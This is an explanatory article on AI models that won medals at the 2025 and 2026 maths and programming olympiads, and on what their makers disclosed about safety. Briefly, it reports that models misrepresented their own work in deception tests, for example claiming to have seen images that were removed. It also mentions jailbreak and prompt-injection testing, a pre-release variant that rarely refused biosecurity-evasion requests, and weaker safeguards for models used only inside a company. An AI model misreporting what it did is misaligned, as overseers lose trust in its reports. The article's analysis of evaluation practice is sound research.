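# Unreleased AI models announced through contest results without safety documentation

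## System cards, releases and unreleased models

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world's leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. The model was not available to the public. Alexander Wei, a researcher who worked on it, described it as an experimental research model, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*, reasoning at this level would not reach the public any time soon. No public document described what safety tests OpenAI had run on the model or how it had performed on them.

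When a large AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a public report on the model's safety tests, their results and the safeguards in place. (Google calls its version a model card.) OpenAI would very probably have published one if it had released the model, but it had announced only a contest result. In mid-2025 there was no settled practice on whether a company that advertises an unreleased model's abilities should also document its safety.

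### What a system card contains

The nearest thing to the missing document is the card for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, a few weeks after the olympiad. Much of the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) concerns behaviour. OpenAI tested whether the model refuses requests for hateful or illegal material, whether known tricks for getting round those refusals ("jailbreaks") work on it, and whether it obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. The company also measured how often it flatters users and how often it gets facts wrong.

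The deception tests show how detailed the GPT-5 system card is. Testers gave the model coding tasks that contained an obstacle, browsing tools that did not work, and questions about images they had removed, then counted how often its answers misrepresented what it had done or seen. On the coding tasks, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave a deceptive answer 17% of the time, compared with 47% for OpenAI's earlier model o3. With the missing images, the rates were 9% and 87%. The card also reports a statistically significant drop on prompts involving hateful threats, where the faster version of GPT-5 did worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o.

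Dangerous-capability tests assess what a malicious user could do with a model's help. They usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and, increasingly, the automation of AI research. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in the biological and chemical category as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for that label. The label activated a set of safeguards.

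Labels like "High" come from a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, when it tests, and what it does if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes these frameworks as typically a series of if-then commitments, in which the company takes a stated measure if a model crosses a stated threshold. According to the report, twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. A framework is a standing policy for all of a company's most capable models, and a system card reports, among much else, one model's results under it.

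In the card, the company then uses the test results and safeguards to explain why it considers the model fit for release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a November 2026 card in which OpenAI rates two new models "Critical", the level above High, for cybersecurity. OpenAI rates one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for AI self-improvement, a first for a model it had deployed externally, and cites the safeguards it had applied in response. Outsiders may think the safeguards are too weak, and Mowshowitz doubts they would be enough if it mattered most, but critics can at least examine the company's stated reasons.

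System cards have become long. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on dangerous capabilities begins on page 71, after chapters on jailbreaks, health advice, alignment (whether the model acts as its developer and users intend) and how easily humans can monitor the model's reasoning. Developers also revise cards after publishing them. Within four weeks of publishing that card, OpenAI corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test and added an appendix on two more models.

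No common standard governs safety documentation, and many developers publish far less than OpenAI. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) surveyed 100 model cards and found technical categories of information in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. It also closely compared documents from five leading developers, and GPT-5's had the most extensive safety-evaluation sections. By OpenAI's usual practice, the document it left out in July 2025 would have been substantial.

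### Why cards come out at release

The practice of tying safety documentation to a model's release comes partly from model cards. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed these in 2019 to tell users of released models what each model was good for and where it performed badly. An unreleased model has no users outside the company that developed it.

Developers have kept to that timing. On 7 July 2025, less than two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the AI company Anthropic proposed minimum rules for the largest developers. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) calls for them to publish a card summarising test procedures, results and mitigations, with sensitive details redacted where necessary. They would publish the card at deployment and update it whenever they substantially revised the model. On its website, OpenAI likewise describes its cards, including the *GPT-6.2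 System Card* (2026), as covering "deployed AI systems".

There is also a practical reason, which is that a model keeps changing until shortly before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example. SecureBio, which tests AI models for their potential to help with biological misuse, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. OpenAI had switched off the separate filters on one early variant so that testers could see how the model behaved without them, and this variant rarely refused requests from a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November. A card published in late October would have described a weakness that OpenAI fixed before anyone could exploit it, but it would also have been more informative about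 the model as it existed then than a card published at release.

Companies sometimes publish details of a model before releasing it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic did this with a model called Mythos, giving detailed benchmark results and disclosing a large increase in its hacking ability.

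### From training to release

Developers first pre-train a large model on enormous quantities of text, images and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant or problem-solver. Developers then make it useful through post-training, typically alternating between training and testing until the results satisfy them.

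Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods of post-training, and the one that matters most for contest results. The model attempts tasks many times, and the training process rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones, so that good attempts become more likely. This works most easily where a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. Proofs are harder to grade because a proof can be mostly right, or right but badly written. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on the olympiad model with Wei, said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that learning to grade outputs that are harder to check contributed a lot to the result.

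Developers can make a model more capable after training by giving it more test-time compute, the computing power it uses while working on a problem. Before the olympiad, the OpenAI team extended the model's working time from the equivalent of a few minutes to hours, and Hsu told Scientific American that the gains were surprising. Developers can also use the extra compute to run several lines of work at once. For example, GPT-5's "pro" setting is the ordinary reasoning model with parallel test-time compute, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 card.

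A developer may also run the model in a scaffold, which is software that makes it try repeatedly, check its work and choose among answers. Scaffolds can also supply tools, such as a calculator or a web browser. OpenAI's olympiad model had no internet access or mathematical software, but this does not show how many attempts it made at each problem or how it chose among them. A score therefore depends on the computing time and scaffold as well as the model, and the same model may do noticeably better or worse under other settings.

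Before release, a developer builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters that can block harmful requests or answers. Some of the safeguards described in a system card are in the product rather than the model, so a research model that was never built into a product may have none of them.

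A developer's own staff are often the first to put a new model to work. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, defines this internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". In other words, the company is using the model for work, not only training or testing it. Apollo Research notes that models used inside a company may have weaker safeguards than public ones and wider permissions, such as permission to change the company's code.

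Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model differently from Apollo, as one that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can also use it. They chose this wording to include cases such as a coding model that a developer sells to customers while also using it to build the next model. Apollo's definition, which depends only on who can use a model, excludes that case. The difference matters less for a model that nobody outside has access to, though such a model must still do privileged work to meet Charnock and colleagues' definition.

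By 2026 OpenAI decided separately whether to move a model from testing to internal use. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards even for internal use because of the model's hacking ability.

External deployment means making a model available to anyone outside the company that built it, and it usually happens in stages. Outside testers may get access first. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before the public did, which literally counts as external deployment, though SecureBio calls it pre-release access. Selected customers may follow. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model went to a limited set of organisations on the first day, and to paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside software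 developers over the following days. General release is when any member of the public can sign up or pay for the model, and the system card has normally been published by then.

### The two contests and their entrants

According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?*, contestants sit one paper on each of two days, with three problems and four and a half hours per paper. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. The problems require written proofs, which can run to several pages, so an answer alone earns little, but graders give partial credit for incomplete arguments. About half of the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one in twelve wins gold. The gold threshold varies from year to year. In 2025 it was 35 points, equivalent to solving five problems perfectly and scoring zero on the sixth.

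In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university students compete in teams of three that share one computer. At the 2025 World Finals, teams had five hours to solve twelve problems. For each problem, a team submits a program, which the judges run on test data the team has not seen. A program that fails any test scores nothing, but the team may correct it and submit again. The judges rank teams by the number of problems solved and break ties by time, adding a twenty-minute penalty for each rejected attempt at a problem the team later solves. The top four teams win gold.

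Both exams measure the ability to solve hard, well-defined problems within a time limit. They don't test how a model responds to a request for help with a weapon, or whether it admits when it has failed.

At the time of its result, OpenAI's IMO model had been trained and tested but not deployed externally. Altman, the company's chief executive, said that OpenAI would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability "for many months", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI’s Experimental AI Matches Gold Medal Math Olympiad Performance, GPT-5 Launch Soon*. Hsu confirmed to Scientific American that GPT-5 did not use the new methods, so its system card, published in August, did not cover them. It is less clear whether the IMO model had been deployed internally. Wei and Hsu talked about training it, running it on an internal test set and giving it the olympiad problems, but did not mention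 colleagues using it in their work. Hsu did say that people at OpenAI were applying the methods beyond mathematics, but this does not show that they were using that particular model.

Google DeepMind's IMO entrant, a version of its Gemini Deep Think system, was not on general release. Eleven days after the result, Google released a weaker version with a model card. At the ICPC in September, Google DeepMind again entered a version that the public could not use. OpenAI entered GPT-5, which by then was public and had a system card, alongside an experimental model that was unreleased and had no card.

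## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced in 2025, and what they left out

### The olympiad results

OpenAI announced its olympiad score on 19 July 2025 in a series of posts on X. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the main ones. Alexander Wei wrote that the model had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. It had worked under the rules for human contestants and written its proofs in natural language without tools. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently, and OpenAI finalised a score only when all three agreed.

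OpenAI picked those graders itself. Wei said it had hired them from outside the company, in *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast interview by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. OpenAI also posted the proofs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so any mathematician could check them. The proofs are hard to read, and Wei called their style "a little atrocious". Noam Brown, who made up the three-person team with Wei and Sheryl Hsu, said they had considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs more readably but had posted the originals for transparency.

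Wei said that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for "several months", while Altman said "many" months. Brown was less definite on the podcast, saying that the team wanted to give mathematicians access to the system and was still working out how.

Google DeepMind followed on Monday 21 July. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's Gemini model, had also scored 35 points by solving the same five problems. The IMO's coordinators, who mark the students' work, had graded its proofs by the same criteria. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score and said graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. Google posted its proofs too.

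In 2024, Google DeepMind scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025, Gemini worked from the official problem statements and finished within the contest's time limit. Google said it would give a version of the model to trusted testers, including mathematicians, and then to subscribers to its AI Ultra plan.

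### Disputes over grading and timing

A score of 35 was the minimum for gold, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have reduced the result to silver. It therefore matters who graded the proofs and how.

vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, describes the normal process from the inside, as a coordinator at both contests. The coordinators first solve the problem themselves and write a marking scheme for partial progress. They read the students' scripts and then meet the leader of each national team, who argues for the highest mark the work can honestly support. On the problem vEnhance helped to grade in 2025, the scheme was harsh, and the problem captain several times had to confirm to a team leader that it really was that strict. These schemes are confidential, so OpenAI's three medallists almost certainly marked without them.

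Google's claim to official grading has drawn objections too. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), by a volunteer who helped set and grade the problems, calls any claim of "officially graded" AI solutions a misrepresentation at best. The volunteer recalls employees of an AI company approaching graders with laptops at a dinner after the closing ceremony and asking them to mark solutions on the spot. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes similar scenes at the closing party and adds that no formal agreement or rules governed AI participation. Neither account names the company. Dolinar's statement shows that the IMO itself stood behind Google's score, but the marking may have been less formal than "officially graded and certified" suggests.

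The scores are probably right. One reader who went through both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 thought that all of them would most likely earn full marks. The limits of the IMO's endorsement matter more here. Google noted at the foot of its announcement that the IMO had confirmed the answers as complete and correct but had not validated the system, the process or the model. In a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Dolinar said that the IMO could not validate the methods, including how much computing power the companies had used, whether any human had been involved, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

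The companies also quarrelled over timing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company held its result back because the IMO's board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received recognition. Brown said that OpenAI spoke to one board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and that nobody requested a longer delay. OpenAI posted its result after the ceremony, at about 6 pm in eastern Australia. Willison, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quotes both men and concludes that Google took part officially and OpenAI did not. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to enter a version of the contest in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI declined because it was working on natural language, and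 Brown said that nobody had offered it a natural-language option. Both accounts can be true if the board gave its full request only to the companies in the official programme. The volunteer grader was unhappy because OpenAI's post appeared within an hour of the students receiving their medals.

### What the companies said about their methods

OpenAI's central claim was that it had not built the model specifically for mathematics. Brown contrasted it with earlier AIs for games such as Go and poker, where researchers spent years getting a system to master a single domain. Wei said that the core team was three people, that the ideas had started to come together about six months before the contest, and that the final push took a couple of months.

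According to Brown, OpenAI had developed general techniques that made its models much better at "hard-to-verify tasks", such as writing proofs. A developer that can grade proofs reliably enough for reinforcement learning might be able to grade other work with no answer key, such as a research plan or a legal argument. Proofs are easier to grade than that kind of work, though. Wei told Scientific American that mathematics is a good proving ground because it is fairly objective, and that readers would disagree more about poetry.

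OpenAI's other main method was test-time compute. Brown told Sequoia that the team had let the model think for hours and had also scaled up parallel computation. This included what he called a multi-agent component, which roughly means that several instances of a model work on a problem together. He added that they probably could not go into much detail about the techniques.

The term "general-purpose" may well fit the training methods, but OpenAI had also prepared the model for mathematics. In a follow-up post, Brown said that OpenAI had spent several months collecting, curating and training on high-quality mathematical data. Brown also said that the same data would go into future models. A participant collected Brown's follow-up posts in *openai claiming gold medal results*, a discussion among Lean users started by Jiang (2025).

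The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said the same reinforcement learning system had helped to train ChatGPT Agent, which was already public. It had also helped to train a model that wrote code for nearly ten hours and came second in the finals of a contest run by AtCoder, a competitive-programming site. Although the olympiad model was experimental, its training was connected to that of OpenAI's products.

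Google DeepMind disclosed a little more about what it did for the olympiad. It used "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several solutions at once and combines them before answering. It trained this version of Gemini with new reinforcement learning techniques that drew on theorem-proving and problem-solving data. It also gave Gemini a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and included general hints about IMO problems in its instructions.

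Willison identified the solutions and hints as the difference from OpenAI's approach. Brown's remark about curated data weakens that contrast, but the hints remain a real difference. Google described them as general and did not include their text in its announcement. A tip to try small cases first would hardly matter, but one that pointed to the right method for a given problem could matter a great deal. Outsiders who got Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, to solve some of the same problems published their prompts, which included instructions to use induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. Google also left unclear whether Gemini had studied the curated solutions in training or could consult them during the exam.

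### Tao's objection

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, argued on the social network Mastodon that an AI's capability varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it gets, and with how its developer reports the results. He criticized the tendency to treat capability as a single quantity, so that a task is either within an AI's reach or not.

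He illustrated this with a national team at the olympiad. The team leader might give the students several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or allow textbooks and computer algebra. The leader might also let all six students work on one problem together, nudge them towards promising approaches, submit only the best of six attempts, or quietly withdraw the team if none looked good. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that could not count on bronze under normal conditions might reliably win gold with some of these changes. He therefore declined to comment on any self-reported AI result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance, and said he was not singling out any one result.

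Some of his conditions look a lot like what the companies described. Parallel computation resembles six students sharing their progress, and Google's tips resemble the leader's nudges. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, made a similar point in Scientific American about models that generate many solutions and choose the strongest. She thought students would also score higher if they could do this.

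Quiet withdrawal is the hardest condition to rule out afterwards. The coordinator's post points out that the IMO publishes a student's mark even if it is zero. A company that does badly, however, can choose not to announce anything. Declaring the attempt and the method beforehand would prevent this.

The main reply to Tao is that these details affect comparisons between models, or between models and students, but matter much less for judging what the systems can do. An ordinary secondary-school student given extra time, teammates and a choice of the best answer would usually still score close to zero. Mathematicians can read the systems' proofs for themselves. If a system needs many copies running in parallel to write them, its owner can also run that many outside the contest.

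This reply is mostly right about whether the companies had systems that could solve these problems. How hard the problems were is a separate question, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The reply is less useful for assessing risk, because a single exam score with no figure for attempts or cost could come from a system that solves such problems cheaply and reliably, or from one that costs a fortune per problem and works one time in fifty.

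### The programming contests

OpenAI used its olympiad model again within weeks, entering the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students, in August. It finished behind only five of the 330 human participants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), Brown said the best core model in the system was the one that had reached gold at the IMO, and that OpenAI had entered it without modification. A light scaffold chose among the answers of several models. Brown's team decided to enter the model after extensive evaluations showed that it was strong in programming as well as mathematics. By August, OpenAI had tested the model well beyond the olympiad problems, but it had mainly given the public another contest score.

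The ICPC World Finals took place in Baku on 4 September, and both companies announced their results on 17 September. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reported that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved 10 of the 12 problems. The model competed remotely under the organisers' guidance, starting ten minutes after the students. It solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours, a result that would have put it second among the 139 university teams.

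Gemini's ten solved problems included one that none of those teams solved. The task was to open and close a network of ducts, fully or partly, so that a set of reservoirs filled as fast as possible. Google explained the solution at some length. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value, worked out the best flow for a given set of values, and then searched for the values that constrained the flow the most.

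Google also described its method in more detail than it had in July. During training, Gemini practised on some of the hardest known coding problems and learned from feedback on its results. In the contest, several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and then revised their work based on all the attempts. Google posted the solutions. The public could use only what Google called a "lightweight version" of the model. Google again noted that the organisers had accepted the answers without validating the system or the model behind them.

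OpenAI solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. An official ICPC judge evaluated its programs in parallel with the students' entries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Willison (2025) quotes Mostafa Rohaninejad, who worked on the project, as saying that the public GPT-5 and the unreleased experimental model both generated solutions, and the experimental model selected which ones to submit. By his account, GPT-5 answered 11 problems correctly, each on the system's first submission, and the experimental model solved the last and hardest problem on the ninth submission. Under ICPC rules, the eight rejected attempts would have added 160 minutes to a team's time, but OpenAI would still have come first because no other team had solved all 12. The models could compile and test their code in a sandbox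 (an isolated computing environment) but had no internet access.

By a rough count of who wrote the accepted programs, the public model, GPT-5, solved 11 problems and the secret experimental model solved one. This suggests that most of the ability on show was already available to anyone with access to GPT-5. But the experimental model chose which of GPT-5's programs to submit. If GPT-5 produced several candidates for a problem and only one worked, the first submission was correct because of the experimental model's choice, and GPT-5 alone might have collected penalties or missed a problem. Rohaninejad did not say how many candidates there were, or how many of the 11 problems the experimental model could have solved by itself, so that model's own score is unknown.

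OpenAI's statements do not settle whether it used the olympiad model at the ICPC. It made that connection explicitly for the IOI in August, but for the ICPC, Rohaninejad referred only to "an experimental reasoning model". The Decoder wrote that "the same models" had already produced the gold-level results at the IMO and the IOI, but this is the outlet's paraphrase. Jakub Pachocki (2025), a senior OpenAI researcher, listed the medals as the work of "our models", which could mean one model or several. OpenAI most likely used the olympiad model or a close relative, since it had done so a month earlier and had again trained nothing specifically for the contest. Even a short system card would normally have included a name for the model.

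### What the four announcements disclosed

The table covers the announcements together with the posts that the companies' researchers made around them.

| | OpenAI, IMO | Google DeepMind, IMO | OpenAI, ICPC | Google DeepMind, ICPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Grader | Three former medallists whom OpenAI hired | IMO coordinators | Official ICPC judge | ICPC, which accepted the solutions |
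| Proofs or code | Public | Public | None in the posts that Willison quotes | Public |
| Training | General-purpose reinforcement learning; curated mathematical data | New reinforcement learning techniques; theorem-proving data; curated solutions | No training specific to the ICPC | Reinforcement learning on very hard coding problems |
| Computing cost | No figure; "hours" of thinking | No figure; within the contest's time limit | No figure | No figure; several agents per problem |
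| Dangerous-capability tests | None | None | None for the experimental model | None |
| Behaviour tests | None; a remark about problem 6 | None | None for the experimental model | None |
| Internal uses | None | None | None | None |
| Release plan | Nothing at this level for "several months" | Trusted testers, then subscribers | None for the experimental model; GPT-5 already public | Lightweight version already public; advances to go into later versions |

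"None" here means the company reported nothing. Either company may have run safety tests on these models without publishing the results, and the announcements are no evidence either way.

Few people seem to have asked for such results at the time. The best-known list of questions came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry. The Decoder reported that he asked how the olympiad model's architecture differed from its predecessors', what each problem had cost, whether OpenAI had trained it on raw or preprocessed data, and how well its abilities would carry over to other sciences. These were good questions, and OpenAI did not answer them, but it could have answered them all without disclosing whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

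The closest thing to safety information was the remark about problem 6. Hsu told Sequoia that the OpenAI team used a lot of computing power on that problem, and that the model eventually returned "no answer" instead of inventing a proof. It scored zero. Wei described this ability to recognise its own limits as an early sign of progress. Brown said a Stanford mathematician had been sending him the same hard problem with every new reasoning model. Earlier models got it wrong, and this one recognised that it could not solve it.

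This is encouraging, because a model that admits failure is easier to trust, but the evidence is two anecdotes, both about mathematics. Brown claimed only that the model acknowledged its ignorance "more frequently" than its predecessors. OpenAI measured how often GPT-5 misrepresented its work across whole sets of tasks, but it published no such figure for the olympiad model. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the model's honesty on problem 6 was typical, or whether it would also be honest in a coding task where it had an incentive to pretend that its program worked.

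## Whether the medals showed a jump in capability

The missing safety documentation matters more if the contest models were far ahead of anything the public could use. They were ahead, but by less than it seemed in July 2025. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reported that researchers had given the same problems to several public models, and that none scored more than 13 points out of 42. Bronze required 19, and the unreleased models scored 35. These results suggested that two companies had made a large advance and documented almost none of it.

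### Five manageable problems and one very hard one

The main argument against a jump comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, and starts with the difficulty of the problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team, rates IMO problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". He rated the six 2025 problems 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Chen's ratings go back to 2000, and in that time only one earlier IMO had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two earlier problems were rated 50.

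This meant that any system whose limit lay between 25 and 50 would have solved five problems, missed the sixth and scored 35, as both companies' systems did. The result therefore couldn't distinguish a slightly better system from a much better one.

The bottom of that range was not new either. In May 2025 Google had announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a national contest with the same format. AlphaProof, Google's specialised 2024 system, had solved one rated 40, so Epoch could not even conclude that language models had caught up with it. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had warned that the baseline was high.

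Epoch also read the proofs. Problem 3, the hardest one the systems solved, concerns a function that must satisfy a divisibility condition for all positive integers. Both the companies' models and human solvers solved it by plugging in different values, especially primes, and building on the results.

Problem 1 fits Epoch's argument less well. It concerns straight lines that cover a triangular grid of points. A person can see that, in all but the smallest cases, one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle, and repeating the step reduces the problem to a grid with three points per side. Chen's reference solution makes this reduction in a sentence, while the companies' models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch guesses that the models just needed more thinking time to find this workaround. But no public model solved the problem in the tests that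 Epoch cites, so the unreleased models did do something here that the public ones had not. Chen had rated the problem the easiest of the six, but his ratings measure difficulty for humans.

### How far public models could get

MathArena, a project that evaluates models on recent contest problems, ran the tests. Each model made four attempts per problem. For each attempt, it wrote 32 solutions and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, and human graders marked the winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an overall score of 31.6%, or about 13 points. It solved problem 3 on at least one attempt and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5. MathArena thought the gaps in those partial solutions were relatively minor and that models might soon close them.

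Epoch estimates that generating 32 solutions takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much computing power as generating one, and MathArena's team said informally that the extra solutions raised scores significantly. The 13 points are therefore more than an ordinary user would have got from a single answer, but well below what the same model could score with a better scaffold.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes such a scaffold. The model is told to value rigour over reaching an answer. It writes a solution, then reviews and improves it. This second pass matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) to think about one request, and it almost always ran out before finishing an olympiad problem. The same model then checks the proof line by line and lists critical errors, which break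 the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but lacks support. The model revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes this check five times, and stops if serious faults keep recurring.

With this scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every problem except problem 6, as did Grok-4 and GPT-5, for five out of six each. If these results are right, an ability that seemed to belong to two unreleased models was already present in a model anyone could pay to use.

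The result warrants caution. Huang and Yang at first gave Gemini hints for problems 1 and 2, then removed the hints and still got correct solutions with more computation. They say only that they ran the whole procedure "some number of times", so Tao's worry about undisclosed attempts applies to them as much as to the companies. They also report no outside grading of their olympiad proofs, though they published the proofs in full. The problems might have been in the training data for GPT-5, which came out after the contest, but could not have been in the data for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok-4.

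The best later check came from MathArena, which ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a different contest, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, held after the code was public. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the code, enough for third place among 434 human participants, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 92nd. This makes the olympiad claim much easier to believe, though it doesn't confirm the olympiad proofs.

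### Evidence for a real advance

Epoch thinks the medals showed that models had become more reliable. The companies' models could submit only one answer per problem, and none of the five proofs had logical gaps. No program can check a proof written in ordinary language, so a system that submits only sound proofs must be fairly good at recognising when its own argument fails, a skill that would be useful well outside mathematics.

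Models released just after the contest did not match this performance. GPT-5 scored 38.1% (16 points) under MathArena's 32-solution method, which is short of bronze. The version of Deep Think that Google released scored 61% in Google's own testing, which is bronze level. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that this version failed all ten attempts at each of two harder problems from the 2024 IMO. Google commissioned the study but did not have editorial control. One of the problems asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board with hidden monsters. The surprising answer is three. Deep Think gave that answer four times, each time with completely incorrect reasoning.

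So there was a gap between the companies' unreleased models and the ones they sold. Huang and Yang's result suggests that the gap was mostly in how much external scaffolding a model needed to produce five sound proofs, and less in whether it could produce them at all.

OpenAI's claim to have general techniques for hard-to-verify tasks may matter more than the score. If the techniques worked equally well outside mathematics, they could have improved the model broadly in ways that five olympiad proofs would barely show. OpenAI published no results that would let outsiders judge this.

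Mowshowitz noted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that prediction markets had not expected the gold-medal result. People inside OpenAI had doubts too. Brown told Sequoia Capital that about two months before the contest, a colleague would have wanted two-to-one odds against a gold medal, which implies a probability below one third. Hsu recalled that a month or two before the contest, the team thought the model still had to improve quite a bit.

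I would give this some weight if the question were whether progress had beaten expectations, since OpenAI's staff knew their own models well.

But the surprise was partly due to luck in which problems were set. Wei told Sequoia that the model would have struggled on some problem sets and done very well on others, and that the 2025 set fell somewhere in the middle. If the set had included two moderately hard problems instead of one very hard one, both companies might have missed gold.

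Outsiders could read the proofs, compare them with Chen's solutions and run Huang and Yang's code, but they could not find out how often the unreleased models would have succeeded on a second try, what each proof cost, or whether the training methods helped with anything besides contests. The public evidence therefore counted against a leap in peak mathematical ability but could not rule out a wider advance.

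### The 2026 olympiad

A year later, Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, had scored full marks, 42 out of 42. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that Huawei also had a perfect score, and that RedNote said its own score came under the IMO's official judging process. The conditions were clearer than in 2025. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) reported that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit by a deadline, and that RedNote said the rules strictly prohibited human intervention. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks. RedNote's model was still in beta when the company announced the result, and the company promised an open release "in the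 near future".

Released models did about as well as the unreleased ones. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) tested five released models on the 2026 IMO problems, which came out after the models' training data ended. They ran each model in its own developer's coding agent and in AutoFyn, a scaffold they had built. A different AI model audited each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes testing the model without tools or a scaffold. The gold threshold in 2026 was 29 points.

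| System | Availability | Score out of 42 | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedNote dots-note-3.0 | Beta; open release promised | 42 | Official, according to RedNote |
| Claude Opus 5 | Released | 42 | Three AI models; human experts checked one proof per problem |
| Claude Fable 5 | Released | 42 in both set-ups | AI audit; medallists reviewed it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Released | 40; 42 in AutoFyn | AI audit; medallists reviewed it |
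| GLM 5.2 | Released | 20.7; 32 in AutoFyn | AI audit; medallists reviewed it |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | Model weights, code and training data public | 30 | Official |

GLM 5.2's score rose from well below gold to above it without any change to the model. The set-ups differed in running time and tools as well as structure, so Hasan and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They also have an interest in AutoFyn performing well. Still, the size of the difference supports the view that a contest score reflects a model and its scaffold together. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) found a similar result with another scaffold, which both GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight model Kimi K3 used to solve formalised versions of all six problems.

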